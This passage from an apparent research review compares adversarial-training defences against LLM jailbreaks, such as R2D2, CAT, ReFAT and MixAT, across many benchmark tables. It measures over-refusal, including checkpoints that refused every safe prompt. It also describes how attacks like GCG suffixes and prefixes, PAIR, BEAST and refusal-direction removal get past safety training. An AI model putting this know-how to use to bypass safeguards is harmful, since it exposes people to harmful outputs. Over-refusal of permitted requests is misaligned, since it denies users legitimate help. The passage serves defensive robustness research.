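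Here *a*ₗ(*x*) is the activation in layer ℓ at the last token of the prompt. Successful prompts from GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN, and handwritten jailbreaks, all shifted the activations roughly opposite to *v*. Restoring the feature to its usual value for harmful requests made these attacks much less successful.

ReFAT subtracts the refusal feature from the activations for harmful requests in half of the training cases and trains the model to refuse anyway. It recomputes the feature every four training steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts. Subtracting the feature removes the model's clearest sign of harm, which is roughly what a successful attack does.

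The paper compares ReFAT with R2D2, CAT and plain refusal training on the same data. The table gives the results for Mistral-7B-Instruct on 400 requests from HarmBench and AdvBench, averaged over three judges. The last column shows the share of 100 harmless XSTest prompts that the model answered.

| Training | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN | Handwritten jailbreaks | Feature removed | XSTest answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
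| None | 63.5% | 69.7% | 77.4% | 72.9% | 85.6% | 92.4% |
| Refusal training | 57.5% | 43.4% | 50.1% | 15.3% | 70.0% | 88.4% |
| R2D2 | 22.7% | 39.5% | 27.4% | 19.2% | 44.6% | 80.0% |
| CAT | 19.9% | 45.7% | 32.4% | 10.1% | 67.2% | 83.6% |
| ReFAT | 16.6% | 21.8% | 28.5% | 6.5% | 21.1% | 88.4% |

The refusal-training row helps isolate the suffixes' contribution. Refusal training alone lowered GCG's success rate by 6 points, and R2D2 lowered it by another 35. Refusal training accounted for 26 of the 30 points by which R2D2 lowered PAIR's success rate, and it worked slightly better than R2D2 against handwritten jailbreaks. On this model, training on suffixes mainly helped against GCG and AutoDAN, and it lowered the XSTest score by 8 points more than refusal training did.

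The results were different for Llama-3-8B. Refusal training hardly changed PAIR's success rate (29.9% before, 29.1% after), while R2D2 lowered it to 19.4%. But R2D2 lowered GCG's success rate only from 27.1% to 22.5%, while CAT lowered it to 11.8%.

R2D2 trains on GCG attacks, so it is odd that it did so little against them, and this baseline may have been weak. The researchers kept R2D2's default settings on both models because small changes often made results much worse. A run on Gemma-7B failed because of memory problems and instability.

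### How much over-refusal depends on the training run

The comparisons used different judges and different harmless prompts, so the numbers below can only be compared within a row. Each cell gives the undefended model's result first, then R2D2's. The first two rows compare the released R2D2 model with Zephyr, and the others compare a chat model before and after R2D2 training.

| Comparison | Judge | Undefended model | GCG | PAIR | Harmless prompts answered |
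|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xhonneux and colleagues | HarmBench | Zephyr 7B | 75% → 0% | 87.5% → 60% | 100% → 42.5% (commands) |
| *MixAT* | Language model | Zephyr 7B | 85% → 0% | 97.5% → 7.5% | 98.8% → 33.6% (XSTest) |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | StrongREJECT | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 16.8% → 0.7% | 17.7% → 6.5% | 97.6% → 93.8% (GPT-4's requests) |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | HarmBench | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 41.7% → 2.8% | 39.0% → 18.0% | As above |
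| *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* | Average of three | Llama-3-8B | 27.1% → 22.5% | 29.9% → 19.4% | 97.2% → 90.2% (XSTest) |
| *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* | Average of three | Mistral-7B-Instruct | 63.5% → 22.7% | 69.7% → 39.5% | 92.4% → 80.0% (XSTest) |

The released model refused 308 of the 5,700 MMLU questions, compared with 14 for the retrained Llama 3 model and 10 for the retrained Mistral model. Running GCG during training therefore does not always cause severe over-refusal.

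A likely reason is that the released model learned to chat and to refuse in the same short run, while the others were already finished chat models. The training data also differed. The Llama 3 and Mistral runs included 150 XSTest prompts with helpful answers, which would have made the XSTest questions in the evaluation easier to recognize as safe. No experiment has separated these causes. The Llama 2 run is the best evidence that R2D2 can combine strong resistance to GCG with little over-refusal, although none of these comparisons included XSTest results for that model.

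PAIR's 7.5% success rate against R2D2 in *MixAT* looks too low, since Sabbaghi and colleagues got 98% on the same weights. Within *MixAT*, PAIR prompts written for a CAT-trained model worked on R2D2 for 20% of requests, more than the prompts written for R2D2 itself. When the requests came from XSTest's harmful prompts instead of HarmBench, PAIR's success rate on R2D2 rose to 87.5%. PAIR's results also vary widely between runs. Three runs against the released CAT model succeeded on 42.5%, 17.5% and 5% of requests.

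### Combining paraphrases with perturbations

*MixAT* is motivated by a weakness in each kind of training. Attacks made of real tokens are realistic but slow to generate. Embedding perturbations are faster, but they stay close to the original request. A paraphrase can be far from the request in embedding space, so training on small perturbations may never include anything like it.

MixAT perturbs the embeddings of paraphrased requests. It takes the paraphrases from PAP, an attack that rewrites requests using 40 persuasion strategies. Half of the training batches use perturbed paraphrases, and the other half use perturbed plain requests. A simpler variant, DualAT, trains on paraphrases and on perturbed requests separately.

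The paper also introduces a stricter measure of robustness, the at-least-one attack success rate (ALO-ASR). It counts a request as broken if any attack in the test succeeds on it:

$$\mathrm{ALO\text{-}ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{a}\; c\big(f(x_i^{(a)}),\, y_i\big)$$

where *x*ᵢ⁽ᵃ⁾ is the prompt that attack *a* produces for request *i*, and *c* is the judge. This reflects the position of an attacker who can keep trying different methods. R2D2's average ASR over the seven tests in the paper, including the plain request, is 21%, but its ALO-ASR is 77.5%. For the released CAT model the figures are 20% and 70%. An average can hide a large weakness to one attack, such as R2D2's to PAP.

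The results below are for Zephyr models and 40 HarmBench requests:

| Training | GCG | PAP | ALO-ASR | Harmless commands answered | XSTest answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 87.5% | 100% | 100% | 98.8% |
| R2D2 | 0% | 65% | 77.5% | 30% | 33.6% |
| CAT | 5% | 40% | 70% | 97.5% | 50.8% |
| Paraphrases only | 55% | 2.5% | 77.5% | 97.5% | 94.0% |
| DualAT | 10% | 2.5% | 22.5% | 85% | 47.2% |
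| MixAT | 12.5% | 0% | 15% | 97.5% | 74.0% |
| MixAT with GCG | 2.5% | 0% | 7.5% | 92.5% | 56.4% |

Training on paraphrases alone protected against paraphrases, but GCG still worked on more than half the requests. CAT did roughly the reverse, resisting GCG better than paraphrases. Combining the two (DualAT) lowered the ALO-ASR to 22.5%, and perturbing the paraphrases themselves (MixAT) lowered it a little further. The gap between DualAT and MixAT is only three of 40 requests, but MixAT also did better at most other mixing ratios and withstood TAP and PAIR, which it had not been trained on.

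MixAT, like R2D2, benefited from updating its attacks as the model changed during training. When the researchers instead generated all the training attacks in advance on the original model, the ALO-ASR doubled on Zephyr and rose from 25% to 52.5% on Llama-3-8B.

MixAT's XSTest result on Zephyr is less reliable, because three trained models that differed only in their random seed answered 62.8%, 74.0% and 88.4% of the safe prompts. Llama-3-8B and two Qwen models answered between 40% and 47% after MixAT training, down from at least 98% before. Those rates are not much better than the released R2D2 model's, so replacing the token search does not by itself prevent severe over-refusal.

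### From embeddings to tokens

Xhonneux and colleagues argue that robustness to continuous perturbations carries over to attacks made of real tokens. The most direct evidence is what happens when someone runs GCG on a model that has only trained on perturbed embeddings. Three teams did this with CAT:

| Comparison | Model | GCG, before → after CAT | PAIR, before → after CAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xhonneux and colleagues | Gemma-2B | 70% → 5% | 27.5% → 15% |
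| | Phi-3-Mini | 25% → 5% | 40% → 40% |
| | Mistral-7B | 87.5% → 17.5% | 90% → 77.5% |
| | Llama-2-7B | 42.5% → 5% | 10% → 0% |
| *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* | Llama-3-8B | 27.1% → 11.8% | 29.9% → 16.1% |
| | Mistral-7B | 63.5% → 19.9% | 69.7% → 45.7% |
| | Gemma-7B | 61.4% → 14.9% | 38.4% → 14.8% |
| *MixAT* | Llama-3-8B | 47.5% → 7.5% | 67.5% → 70% |
| | Qwen2.5-14B | 70% → 5% | 82.5% → 72.5% |
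| | Qwen2.5-32B | 70% → 12.5% | 97.5% → 65% |

GCG's success rate fell by more than half in every row. This is good evidence that training on perturbed embeddings also protects against suffixes, at least for GCG with its usual suffix length and number of steps. The perturbations seem to matter, because fine-tuning Gemma-2B with CAPO's preference loss but without perturbations lowered GCG's success rate by only 2.5 points.

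PAIR's success rate fell much less reliably, and it did not fall at all for Phi-3-Mini or, in one of two tests, for Llama-3-8B. CAT therefore shares R2D2's weakness to readable attacks, even though it never trains on a suffix. Neither method rewords the harmful requests it trains on, and this, rather than the suffixes, may explain much of why R2D2's robustness is narrow.

Xhonneux and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.99, with a p-value of 0.0075, between a model's loss under the embedding attack and its loss under GCG. They suggest that the quick embedding attack could replace GCG in model evaluations. But these numbers match a sample of only four data points, for which the p-value is one minus the size of the correlation. The points are versions of the same small Gemma model, trained with different perturbation limits. A stronger training attack would probably raise both losses,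 so the correlation is weak evidence that the embedding attack could rank models trained in different ways.

There is also no mathematical guarantee that robustness to CAT's perturbations carries over to GCG's suffixes. CAT moves the embeddings of the request by a small distance and adds no tokens, while GCG leaves the request unchanged and adds about 20 tokens. The only input the two methods have in common is the unmodified request, so a model could resist every perturbation within CAT's limit and still be vulnerable to suffixes.

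The suffixes that still broke the Llama 3 model trained with ReFAT often made it answer in Italian or in slang. *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* attributes this to deriving the refusal feature from ordinary English instructions, which may not capture how the model recognizes harm in other kinds of language.

Token search can add protection beyond what continuous training provides. In *MixAT*, GCG succeeded on 12.5% of requests against the Zephyr model and 22.5% against Llama-3-8B. Adding GCG suffixes, each optimized for 100 search steps, to a tenth of the training prompts cut both success rates to 2.5%. This made training take about eight times as long on both models.

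## Longer, moved and unfamiliar suffixes

Each of R2D2's training attacks is a harmful request followed by a string that GCG has optimized. An attacker can depart from that pattern and still use gibberish by making the string longer, generating it with a different search program, or placing it somewhere other than the end of the prompt. The evidence on length and search programs comes from chat models trained with roughly R2D2's method. There is less evidence on position, and some of it comes from classifiers, which output a label instead of text.

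### Training on short suffixes and testing on long ones

A longer suffix gives the attacker more tokens to adjust, which usually makes the attack stronger, but optimizing it during training takes more memory and time. Fu and colleagues claim that a model can withstand suffixes of *M* tokens if the training suffixes have a length of order √*M*. Doubling the training length would then be enough to withstand attacks four times as long.

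To test this, they ran GCG while fine-tuning five chat models: Vicuna-7B, Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each run used one suffix length of 5, 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 tokens. They then attacked every trained model with suffixes of eight lengths between 5 and 120 tokens. The harmful requests came from HarmBench's training set and the ordinary instructions from Alpaca. The loss was the toward-only objective with α = 0.2, and the refusals were four stock sentences.

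The training method has no persistent pool. Each of the 125 weight updates used eight suffixes, each optimized for 150 GCG steps with 64 candidates per step. That makes 9.6 million candidate evaluations, close to the 10.2 million in R2D2's published run at the usual 512 candidates per step. Fu and colleagues used a quarter as many weight updates as R2D2.

For each of 100 requests, half from HarmBench and half from AdvBench, the model wrote ten replies to the attack prompt, and the attack succeeded if HarmBench's judge flagged even one. The clearest numbers are for Vicuna-13B, a larger model that Fu and colleagues added as a check. The ratio in the table is √*M*ₜₑₛₜ / *M*ₜᵣₐᵢₙ, where *M*ₜₑₛₜ is the attack's suffix length and *M*ₜᵣₐᵢₙ is the suffix length used in training.

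| Suffix length in the GCG attack | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 | 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR, no adversarial training | 92% | 94% | 99% | 96% | 98% | 96% | 99% | 98% |
| ASR, trained on 5 tokens | 11% | 19% | 30% | 53% | 55% | 67% | 70% | 68% |
| Ratio, trained on 5 tokens | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.89 | 1.26 | 1.55 | 1.79 | 2.00 | 2.19 |
| ASR, trained on 20 tokens | 12% | 9% | 11% | 6% | 6% | 6% | 8% | 7% |
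| Ratio, trained on 20 tokens | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

For the 120-token attack, the ratio is √120 / 5 ≈ 2.19 for the model trained on 5-token suffixes and √120 / 20 ≈ 0.55 for the model trained on 20-token suffixes. The attack succeeds 68% of the time against the first model and 7% against the second. Training on 5-token suffixes protected well against 5-token attacks but gave little protection against long ones, while training on 20-token suffixes protected against attacks of every length up to 120 tokens.

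The results on the five smaller models were similar. Training on 20 tokens lowered the ASR by at least 30% in every setting. When GCG was also the test attack, the ratio and the ASR correlated above 0.7 on every model. In the first version of the paper, which covered two attacks, the correlation ranged from 0.76 on Llama-3-8B to 0.93 on Vicuna-7B.

These correlations are good evidence that both lengths matter, but not that the square root is the right formula. Any formula that rises with the attack length and falls with the training length would correlate with the ASR. For the 16 trained results in the table, the correlation is 0.97 with √*M*ₜₑₛₜ / *M*ₜᵣₐᵢₙ and 0.90 with the plain ratio *M*ₜₑₛₜ / *M*ₜᵣₐᵢₙ. For the models trained on 20 tokens, the ASR shows no upward trend as attacks get longer, so the table can't show at what length that protection would stop working.

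The long attacks may also have been weaker than they could be. GCG ran for 500 steps at every suffix length and changes one token per step, so each position can change 25 times on average in a 20-token suffix but only about four times in a 120-token suffix. Each step also tried 64 candidates instead of the usual 512. This budget was enough for long suffixes to break the model trained on 5 tokens. But hardened models can require far more search to break, as in the "purple" experiments, and the 500-step results don't show how the 20-token model would do against a larger search.

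Training on shorter suffixes saves a moderate amount of time. Training on 50-token suffixes took up to about 20 hours, 30% to 60% longer than training on suffixes of 20 or 30 tokens.

### Where the square root comes from

Fu and colleagues derived the square root from a system much simpler than a chat model. The system learns in context, which means it works out a task from examples in the prompt without changing its weights. The prompt contains *N* examples (*x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ), followed by a new input *x*_q whose label the model must predict. Every label is *y* = *w*ᵀ*x*, where the vector *w* is hidden and changes from prompt to prompt, so the task is linear regression.

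The attacker appends *M* further examples, which play the role of the suffix. The labels stay correct, but the attacker may shift each input by a distance of up to ε to make the prediction as wrong as possible. The model has one layer of attention without the usual softmax, and with the starting weights that the proof assumes, its prediction simplifies to

$$\hat{y} = \Big(\frac{1}{N+M}\sum_{i=1}^{N+M} y_i x_i\Big)^{\!\top} A\, x_q$$

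Everything the model learns is in the matrix *A*. The attacker can only affect the average in brackets. Each shifted example moves that average a little, and *M* shifts in the same direction move it by an amount proportional to *M*. The loss is the squared error, so the damage grows roughly with *M*². In the proof this appears as

$$\psi(M) = \frac{M^2\,\mathrm{Tr}(\Lambda)}{(N+M)^2}$$

where Λ is the covariance matrix of the inputs and Tr(Λ), its trace, is the sum of their variances.

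Adversarial training with suffixes of length *M*ₜᵣₐᵢₙ leads to

$$A = \big(\Gamma\Lambda + \epsilon^2\,\psi(M_{\text{train}})\,I\big)^{-1}\Lambda$$

where Γ is close to Λ when the prompt is long. The ψ term makes *A* smaller. A model with a small *A* relies less on its examples, so tampering with them has less effect. Ridge regression, a standard statistical method, also shrinks its estimates to make them less sensitive to noise.

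The test attack contributes a factor of ψ(*M*ₜₑₛₜ) to the error. The shrinkage from training counts twice, because *A* enters the squared error twice. If neither suffix is much longer than the original prompt, this gives

$$\frac{\psi(M_{\text{test}})}{\psi(M_{\text{train}})^2} \;\propto\; N^2\,\frac{M_{\text{test}}^2}{M_{\text{train}}^4} \;=\; N^2\Big(\frac{\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}}{M_{\text{train}}}\Big)^4$$

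The full bound on the error under attack, for inputs with *d* dimensions and ε of order √*d*, is

$$\mathcal{O}(d) + \mathcal{O}\Big(\frac{d^2}{N}\Big) + \mathcal{O}\Big(N^2\,\frac{M_{\text{test}}^2}{M_{\text{train}}^4}\Big)$$

Only the last term depends on the suffix lengths. Making the attack suffix four times as long multiplies that term by 16, and doubling the training suffix length divides it by 16. Increasing the training suffix from 5 to 20 tokens divides it by 256.

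### What a regression bound can show about chat models

The derivation explains why training against a few adversarial items could protect against many more. Unlike most theory in this area, it also produced a ratio that Fu and colleagues could check on real models.

However, the bound is only a loose upper limit on the error. The exact training problem was too hard to solve, so the proof minimizes a simpler formula that always lies above the true loss. The resulting bound is never below 2Tr(Λ). A model that ignores its examples and always answers zero has an expected error of ½Tr(Λ), a quarter of that, and no suffix can raise it. The bound therefore never guarantees that the trained model does better than one that always answers zero. Longer training suffixes also shrink *A*, which moves the trained model closer to always answering zero.

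Refusing everything is the chat model's equivalent of answering zero. The regression problem has no counterpart to the loss on harmless requests, so the theory has no bearing on over-refusal. Fu and colleagues argue that this omission hardly matters because they study only robustness, which is fair as far as robustness is concerned.

"Of order √*M*" also describes how the required length grows, and doesn't mean that training on √*M* tokens is as good as training on *M*. Suppose there are 100 original examples with 10 independent dimensions of variance 1, ε² is 10, and the attacker appends 100 more examples. The bound, before it is simplified into orders of growth, is then about 443 without adversarial training, 160 after training on suffixes of length 10, and 21 after training on length 100. Training at the square-root length lowers the bound a lot, but leaves it almost eight times as high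 as training at the full length does.

Because of the factor *N*², a longer original prompt also requires a longer training suffix, which must grow like √(*N* · *M*ₜₑₛₜ) to keep the last term constant. The experiments varied the suffix lengths but not the length of the original prompt, so they don't test this part of the formula.

Unlike the regression model, chat models have dozens of nonlinear layers. The attacker picks whole tokens instead of shifting vectors, and the outcome is compliance or refusal instead of a squared error. The case for short training suffixes in chat models therefore depends almost entirely on the experiments.

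### Attacks that the training did not include

Fu and colleagues also attacked the GCG-trained models with four other suffix methods. BEAST builds a suffix one token at a time without gradients, keeping several promising versions at each step. AmpleGCG is a language model trained to write suffixes. A method by Zhu and colleagues, which shares the name AutoDAN with another attack, uses gradients to write more readable suffixes. GCQ needs only a second model and the ability to query the target.

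GCG training worked very well against AmpleGCG and this version of AutoDAN. BEAST succeeded more often, but its ASR stayed at or below 50% on models trained with 20-token suffixes. The length ratio also predicted the success of these attacks less well, and for several of them the correlation was not statistically significant on some models. In the paper's first version, the correlation for BEAST was 0.58 to 0.68 on three models, but only 0.29 on Mistral-7B and 0.26 on Llama-3-8B.

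The correlation can be weak because a model resists an attack at every length, which leaves little variation in the success rate. When Mistral-7B was trained on 20-token suffixes, BEAST's success rate was between 8% and 13% at all eight lengths. Training on 30-token suffixes raised that range to between 12% and 22%, so longer training suffixes did not reliably help against a search that the model hadn't trained on.

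BEAST succeeded on 19% to 27% of requests against the released Mistral model with circuit breakers, and GCG on 20% to 28%. GCG succeeded on 6% to 11% after adversarial training on 20-token suffixes. On Llama-3-8B, the two defences were about equal. The Mistral comparison is a little unfair because the defences started from different releases of the model.

Fu and colleagues found similar results when they trained models on BEAST suffixes instead of GCG suffixes. Training Vicuna-7B and Qwen2.5-7B on 30-token BEAST suffixes reduced the ASR from nearly 100% to around 20%, and the length ratio predicted GCG's success about as well as it had after GCG training.

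Training on adversarial suffixes lowered the success rates of two attacks that don't use suffixes, but only DeepInception's fell to 0%. DeepInception is a fixed, handwritten role-play prompt. On Vicuna-7B, its success rate fell from 76% to 39% after training on 5-token suffixes, to 15% with 10 tokens and to 0% with 20. On Qwen2.5-7B, training on 5-token suffixes lowered it from 89% to 0%. PAIR's success rate fell from 84% to between 42% and 55% on Vicuna-7B and from 71% to about 25% on Qwen2.5-7B, and longer training suffixes did not lower it further.

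R2D2 shows a similar gap between handwritten templates and PAIR. Since Fu and colleagues used different base models and neither an away loss nor a pool, the gap probably comes more from training on suffixes in general than from the details of R2D2. Making the suffixes longer does not add reworded requests to the training data.

This training made the models somewhat less useful, as measured by AlpacaEval, although their win rates against text-davinci-003 stayed near or above 50%. AlpacaEval consists of ordinary instructions, so good scores on it do not rule out over-refusal, and the paper reports no separate over-refusal test.

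### Does a larger model learn more from the same attacks?

The smallest chat models often fail to refuse harmful requests even without an attack, which makes it difficult to compare chat models across a wide range of sizes. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) used classifiers instead. They gave Pythia models (7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 models (0.5 to 7 billion) a new output layer that produces a label, and adversarially trained them.

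The adversarial training used only classification tasks. The models had to spot spam, tell positive film reviews from negative ones, or pick the more helpful or more harmless of two conversations. In two artificial tasks, they had to judge whether two passwords match and which of two words is longer. The paper's only text-generation task, refusing StrongREJECT's harmful requests, uses Qwen2.5 chat models that did not receive this training. For the classifiers, the attack success rate is the share of correctly classified examples that they misclassify under attack.

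In each round, Howe and colleagues ran GCG on 200 examples with 10-token suffixes and added the resulting attacks to a pool. They then trained the model on 1,000 examples, drawing up to 800 from the pool and favoring recent attacks and those with a high loss. They did not optimize stored suffixes further, whereas R2D2 keeps optimizing the suffixes it stores.

They also raised the number of GCG steps gradually from 8 to 64 over the run. At a fixed strength, the attack hardly ever succeeded in the later rounds, which left the model with little to learn from. R2D2 has no such schedule, so it could well have the same problem late in its run.

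Adversarial training improved robustness at every model size. On several tasks, the attack success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds, and further rounds brought it below 5%. Larger models needed fewer examples to reach a given level of robustness, but they needed more computation because each pass through a larger model takes more of it. Large models that were more robust at the start stayed ahead, but training did not widen their lead.

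Before adversarial training, larger models were not reliably harder to fool. On film reviews, GCG fooled the smallest Pythia model almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. But on spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters did worse than one with 124 million.

Accuracy on unattacked examples mostly held steady or improved, whereas chat models over-refused. The training data may explain the difference. Howe and colleagues attacked examples of both classes, so the classifier can't infer the correct label from the presence of a suffix and still has to read the text. In R2D2's data, every prompt with a GCG suffix is paired with a refusal, so the model can easily lower its loss by refusing more often.

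The robustness carried over to some new attacks. Models of all sizes that had trained on attacks of at most 64 GCG steps also resisted attacks of 128 steps, as well as a weaker form of BEAST than the one Fu and colleagues used. Training on suffixes of random tokens helped much less. It lowered GCG's success rate on small models from above 95% to below 75% and did less for large ones. Howe and colleagues suspect that the small models learned a crude rule for handling unexpected text at the end of the input.

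Howe and colleagues also compared how much computation each side needs. At every model size they studied, when the defender doubled the computation used for adversarial training, the attacker needed more computation to keep a 2% success rate, but less than twice as much. The balance shifted toward the defender as models grew, so they suggest that attacking could eventually take more computation than defending if the trend continues. That is a long extrapolation from classifiers with at most 12 billion parameters, and the balance was worse for the defender when the attacker used a new method or position.

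### Moving the adversarial tokens

GCG works on any tokens the attacker controls, wherever they are in the prompt. Howe and colleagues tested their classifiers, which were trained against suffix attacks, with adversarial tokens 90% of the way through the text and then at the start.

When the adversarial tokens were near the end of the input, large Pythia models kept most of their robustness, while small ones improved more slowly during training or stopped improving. Task difficulty also mattered. The 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model was robust to the moved tokens when classifying spam but not when picking the more harmless conversation. When the tokens were at the front, no model of any size was reliably robust. This prefix result is based on one training seed because the attack took a lot of compute, but it held across the tasks tested.

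A likely reason is that each token's internal representation in these models depends only on the tokens before it. A suffix can therefore influence only what comes after it, while a prefix can also change how the model represents the request itself. Training only on suffixes includes no requests whose representations an attacker has altered in this way.

In *Beyond Suffixes*, Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026) attacked chat models with GCG tokens optimized for a position either before or after each of 100 AdvBench requests, and used GPT-4 to judge the replies. They then moved the same tokens to the other end of the request without optimizing them further. In the "either position" columns, an attack counts as successful if it worked in at least one of the two positions.

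| Model | Prefix, in place | Prefix, either position | Suffix, in place | Suffix, either position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B | 10% | 15% | 11% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% | 61% | 45% | 46% |
| Mistral-7B | 71% | 80% | 94% | 94% |
| Llama-2-7B | 35% | 36% | 40% | 41% |
| Vicuna-7B | 83% | 99% | 91% | 97% |

Prefix attacks did clearly better on Qwen2.5 and suffix attacks on Mistral, so testing only suffixes would make Qwen2.5 look safer than it is. The "either position" figures are somewhat harder to interpret because the attacker gets two attempts instead of one and Eddoubi and colleagues did not compare this with two attempts in the same position.

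Replaying the tokens on other models gives stronger evidence that position matters. Suffixes made on Llama-2-7B worked on 24% of requests against Vicuna, and on 73% when the attacker could also try them at the front. The front position therefore worked on at least 49% of requests, about twice as many as the original position. Suffixes from the other three models also worked on more requests against Vicuna after the move. Prefixes that GCG had optimized on those four models worked on about half the requests. Vicuna may simply be vulnerable to strange text in front of a request, which a test with random tokens could have checked.

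Prefixes and suffixes also seem to work differently inside the models. Eddoubi and colleagues measured attention to each part of the prompt while the models produced the target string. In successful suffix attacks, the later layers attended more to the adversarial tokens. In successful prefix attacks, most layers attended mainly to the request itself. The researchers point out that attention is a rough measure of influence, but the result fits the idea that a prefix changes how the model represents the request instead of drawing attention away from it.

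None of these five chat models had been trained against GCG, and the classifiers that were did not generate replies. The two papers together make it doubtful that R2D2's robustness would extend to prefixes, but neither tested this. R2D2 could easily add prefixes to its training by placing the optimized tokens before the request in some of its 180 test cases, without changing the losses or the pool. Each GCG step would take longer, because changing a token before the request forces the model to process the whole request again.

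## Attacking R2D2 checkpoints afresh in 2026

Most tests of R2D2 used the model that Mazeika and colleagues released, which comes from the end of a single training run. Lan and colleagues repeated the training on the same base model and saved a checkpoint, a copy of the weights, after every fifth update. This let them track robustness and helpfulness during training and run GCG afresh on several checkpoints. GCG broke their final model far more often than it had broken the released one.

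### The rerun

Lan and colleagues trained the model for 500 updates with the published pool settings, using UltraChat as the harmless data. They used LoRA, which freezes the model's weights and trains a small set of added ones, and they added these only to the attention layers. As a control, they trained a second model on UltraChat alone, with the same LoRA setup, random seed and number of updates.

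They also describe the losses in more detail than the published algorithm does. If *p*ᵢ is the probability of the *i*-th target token given the tokens before it, their objective is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + 0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{away}} + 0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{toward}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{away}} = \operatorname*{mean}_i \begin{cases} -\log(1-p_i) & \text{if } p_i \ge e^{-5} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

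The model cannot satisfy this away loss by avoiding only the first word of the target, as it could with the whole-string version. Target tokens with a probability below the cut-off of *e*⁻⁵, about 0.7%, no longer count toward the loss.

R2D2 training took 187 GPU-hours on H100s, while the control took about two GPU-hours on slower cards. LoRA reduces the number of weights to train, but that saves little computation when nearly all of it goes into running the model on candidate suffixes.

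### Robustness that faded during training

For the replayed attacks, Lan and colleagues made one set of GCG prompts on a fixed source checkpoint and tried it on all the others. At updates 50, 250 and 500, they also generated new attacks against the R2D2 model with GCG and AutoDAN. AutoDAN evolves readable prompts from handwritten ones. The attacks cover 400 HarmBench requests. The last two columns give the share of XSTest's safe prompts that each model refused, wholly or in part.

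| Update | Replayed GCG, control | Replayed GCG, R2D2 | Regenerated GCG, R2D2 | Regenerated AutoDAN, R2D2 | Safe prompts refused, control | Safe prompts refused, R2D2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 6.4% | 100% |
| 100 | 57.0% | 0% | – | – | 8.0% | 100% |
| 250 | 58.8% | 3.5% | 41.5% | 15.8% | 7.6% | 66.4% |
| 500 | 57.8% | 25.0% | 61.3% | 27.0% | 7.6% | 22.8% |

At update 50 no attack worked, but the model also refused all 60 harmless prompts it was given, which covered writing, coding, reasoning and everyday questions. Three annotators graded its responses.

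By update 500, the R2D2 model gave fully helpful answers to 15 of the 60 prompts and at least partly helpful answers to 52. The control, which had no adversarial training, gave fully helpful answers to 13 and at least partly helpful answers to all 60. The finished R2D2 model was therefore almost as useful as the control, although neither was very good.

The attacks began to work over the same period. At update 250, the replayed prompts succeeded on 14 of the 400 requests, while regenerated GCG succeeded on 166. Replaying only old attacks would therefore have made this checkpoint look almost immune. The checkpoint was also a poor compromise, because it still refused two thirds of the safe prompts.

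It is hard to tell how much protection was left at update 500, because Lan and colleagues did not regenerate attacks on the control. GCG succeeded 61.3% of the time on R2D2, compared with 57.8% for attacks replayed on the control, but regenerated attacks would probably have succeeded more often on the control too.

Scores on StrongREJECT, the stricter measure, show a milder version of the same pattern. R2D2's score roughly doubled, from 0.126 at the first checkpoint with stable refusals to 0.264 at update 500. The control's score also roughly doubled, from 0.217 to 0.465. Some of R2D2's starting score is probably judging error, because that checkpoint refused every safe prompt.

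The study did not test why the protection faded. Perhaps once the model refuses everything, the away and toward losses have almost nothing left to correct, so the harmless conversations would dominate the updates and teach the model to answer again. The pool is supposed to counter this by finding suffixes that have started to work, but five GCG steps at a time may find too few.

### Where the refusal signal sits

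To find the signal behind refusals, Lan and colleagues started as ReFAT does, by subtracting the average activations for safe prompts from the average for harmful ones. They did this at each of the prompt's last five token positions, in every layer except those in the last fifth of the network, which gave them many candidate directions.

A direction was eligible only if removing it hardly changed the model's next-token probabilities on safe prompts. The limit was an average KL divergence (a standard measure of how much two distributions differ) of 0.10. From the eligible directions, they chose the one that was best at making safe prompts look harmful inside the model when added and harmful prompts look safe when removed.

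Mistral 7B has 32 layers, numbered from 0. Up to update 100, the best direction in the R2D2 model was in layer 23 or 24, but at updates 250 and 500 it was in layer 0. In the control, it was already in an early layer by update 50.

Saying that the refusal signal moved to the front of the network would be slightly misleading. The direction in layer 0 steers much less well than the earlier directions. The part of its score that measures how harmful it makes safe prompts look was about 0.20, compared with 0.97 for the earlier ones. Lan and colleagues point out that directions in the late layers may still separate harmful prompts from safe ones but fail the limit on side effects. The signal may have stayed where it was but become entangled with whatever the model uses to answer safe prompts.

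There was no sign that training against attacks had given the model several independent refusal signals, all of which an attack would have to defeat. At every checkpoint analysed, the candidate directions lay almost entirely along one line, with an effective rank (roughly, the number of separate directions in use) of about 1.24.

The amount of rotation does not explain the robustness either. Between the first stable refusals and update 500, the main directions turned by up to 43° in the R2D2 model and up to 53° in the control, which was less robust to the replayed attacks. The control had slightly longer to drift because its first stable refusals came at update 5, compared with update 30 for R2D2.

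### Removing the signal made the model refuse more

Lan and colleagues then removed the chosen direction from the model's activations while it generated replies. In a stronger version, they removed the three main directions at the same layer. The last two columns show results for the 60 harmless prompts.

| Update | Removed | Replayed GCG | Safe XSTest prompts refused | Fully helpful | At least partly helpful |
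|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | Nothing | 3.5% | 66.4% | 15.0% | 63.3% |
| 250 | One direction | 0.3% | 76.4% | 11.7% | 56.7% |
| 250 | Three directions | 0% | 98.8% | 5.0% | 25.0% |
| 500 | Nothing | 25.0% | 22.8% | 25.0% | 86.7% |
| 500 | One direction | 0.3% | 36.4% | 16.7% | 71.7% |
| 500 | Three directions | 0% | 96.8% | 3.3% | 38.3% |

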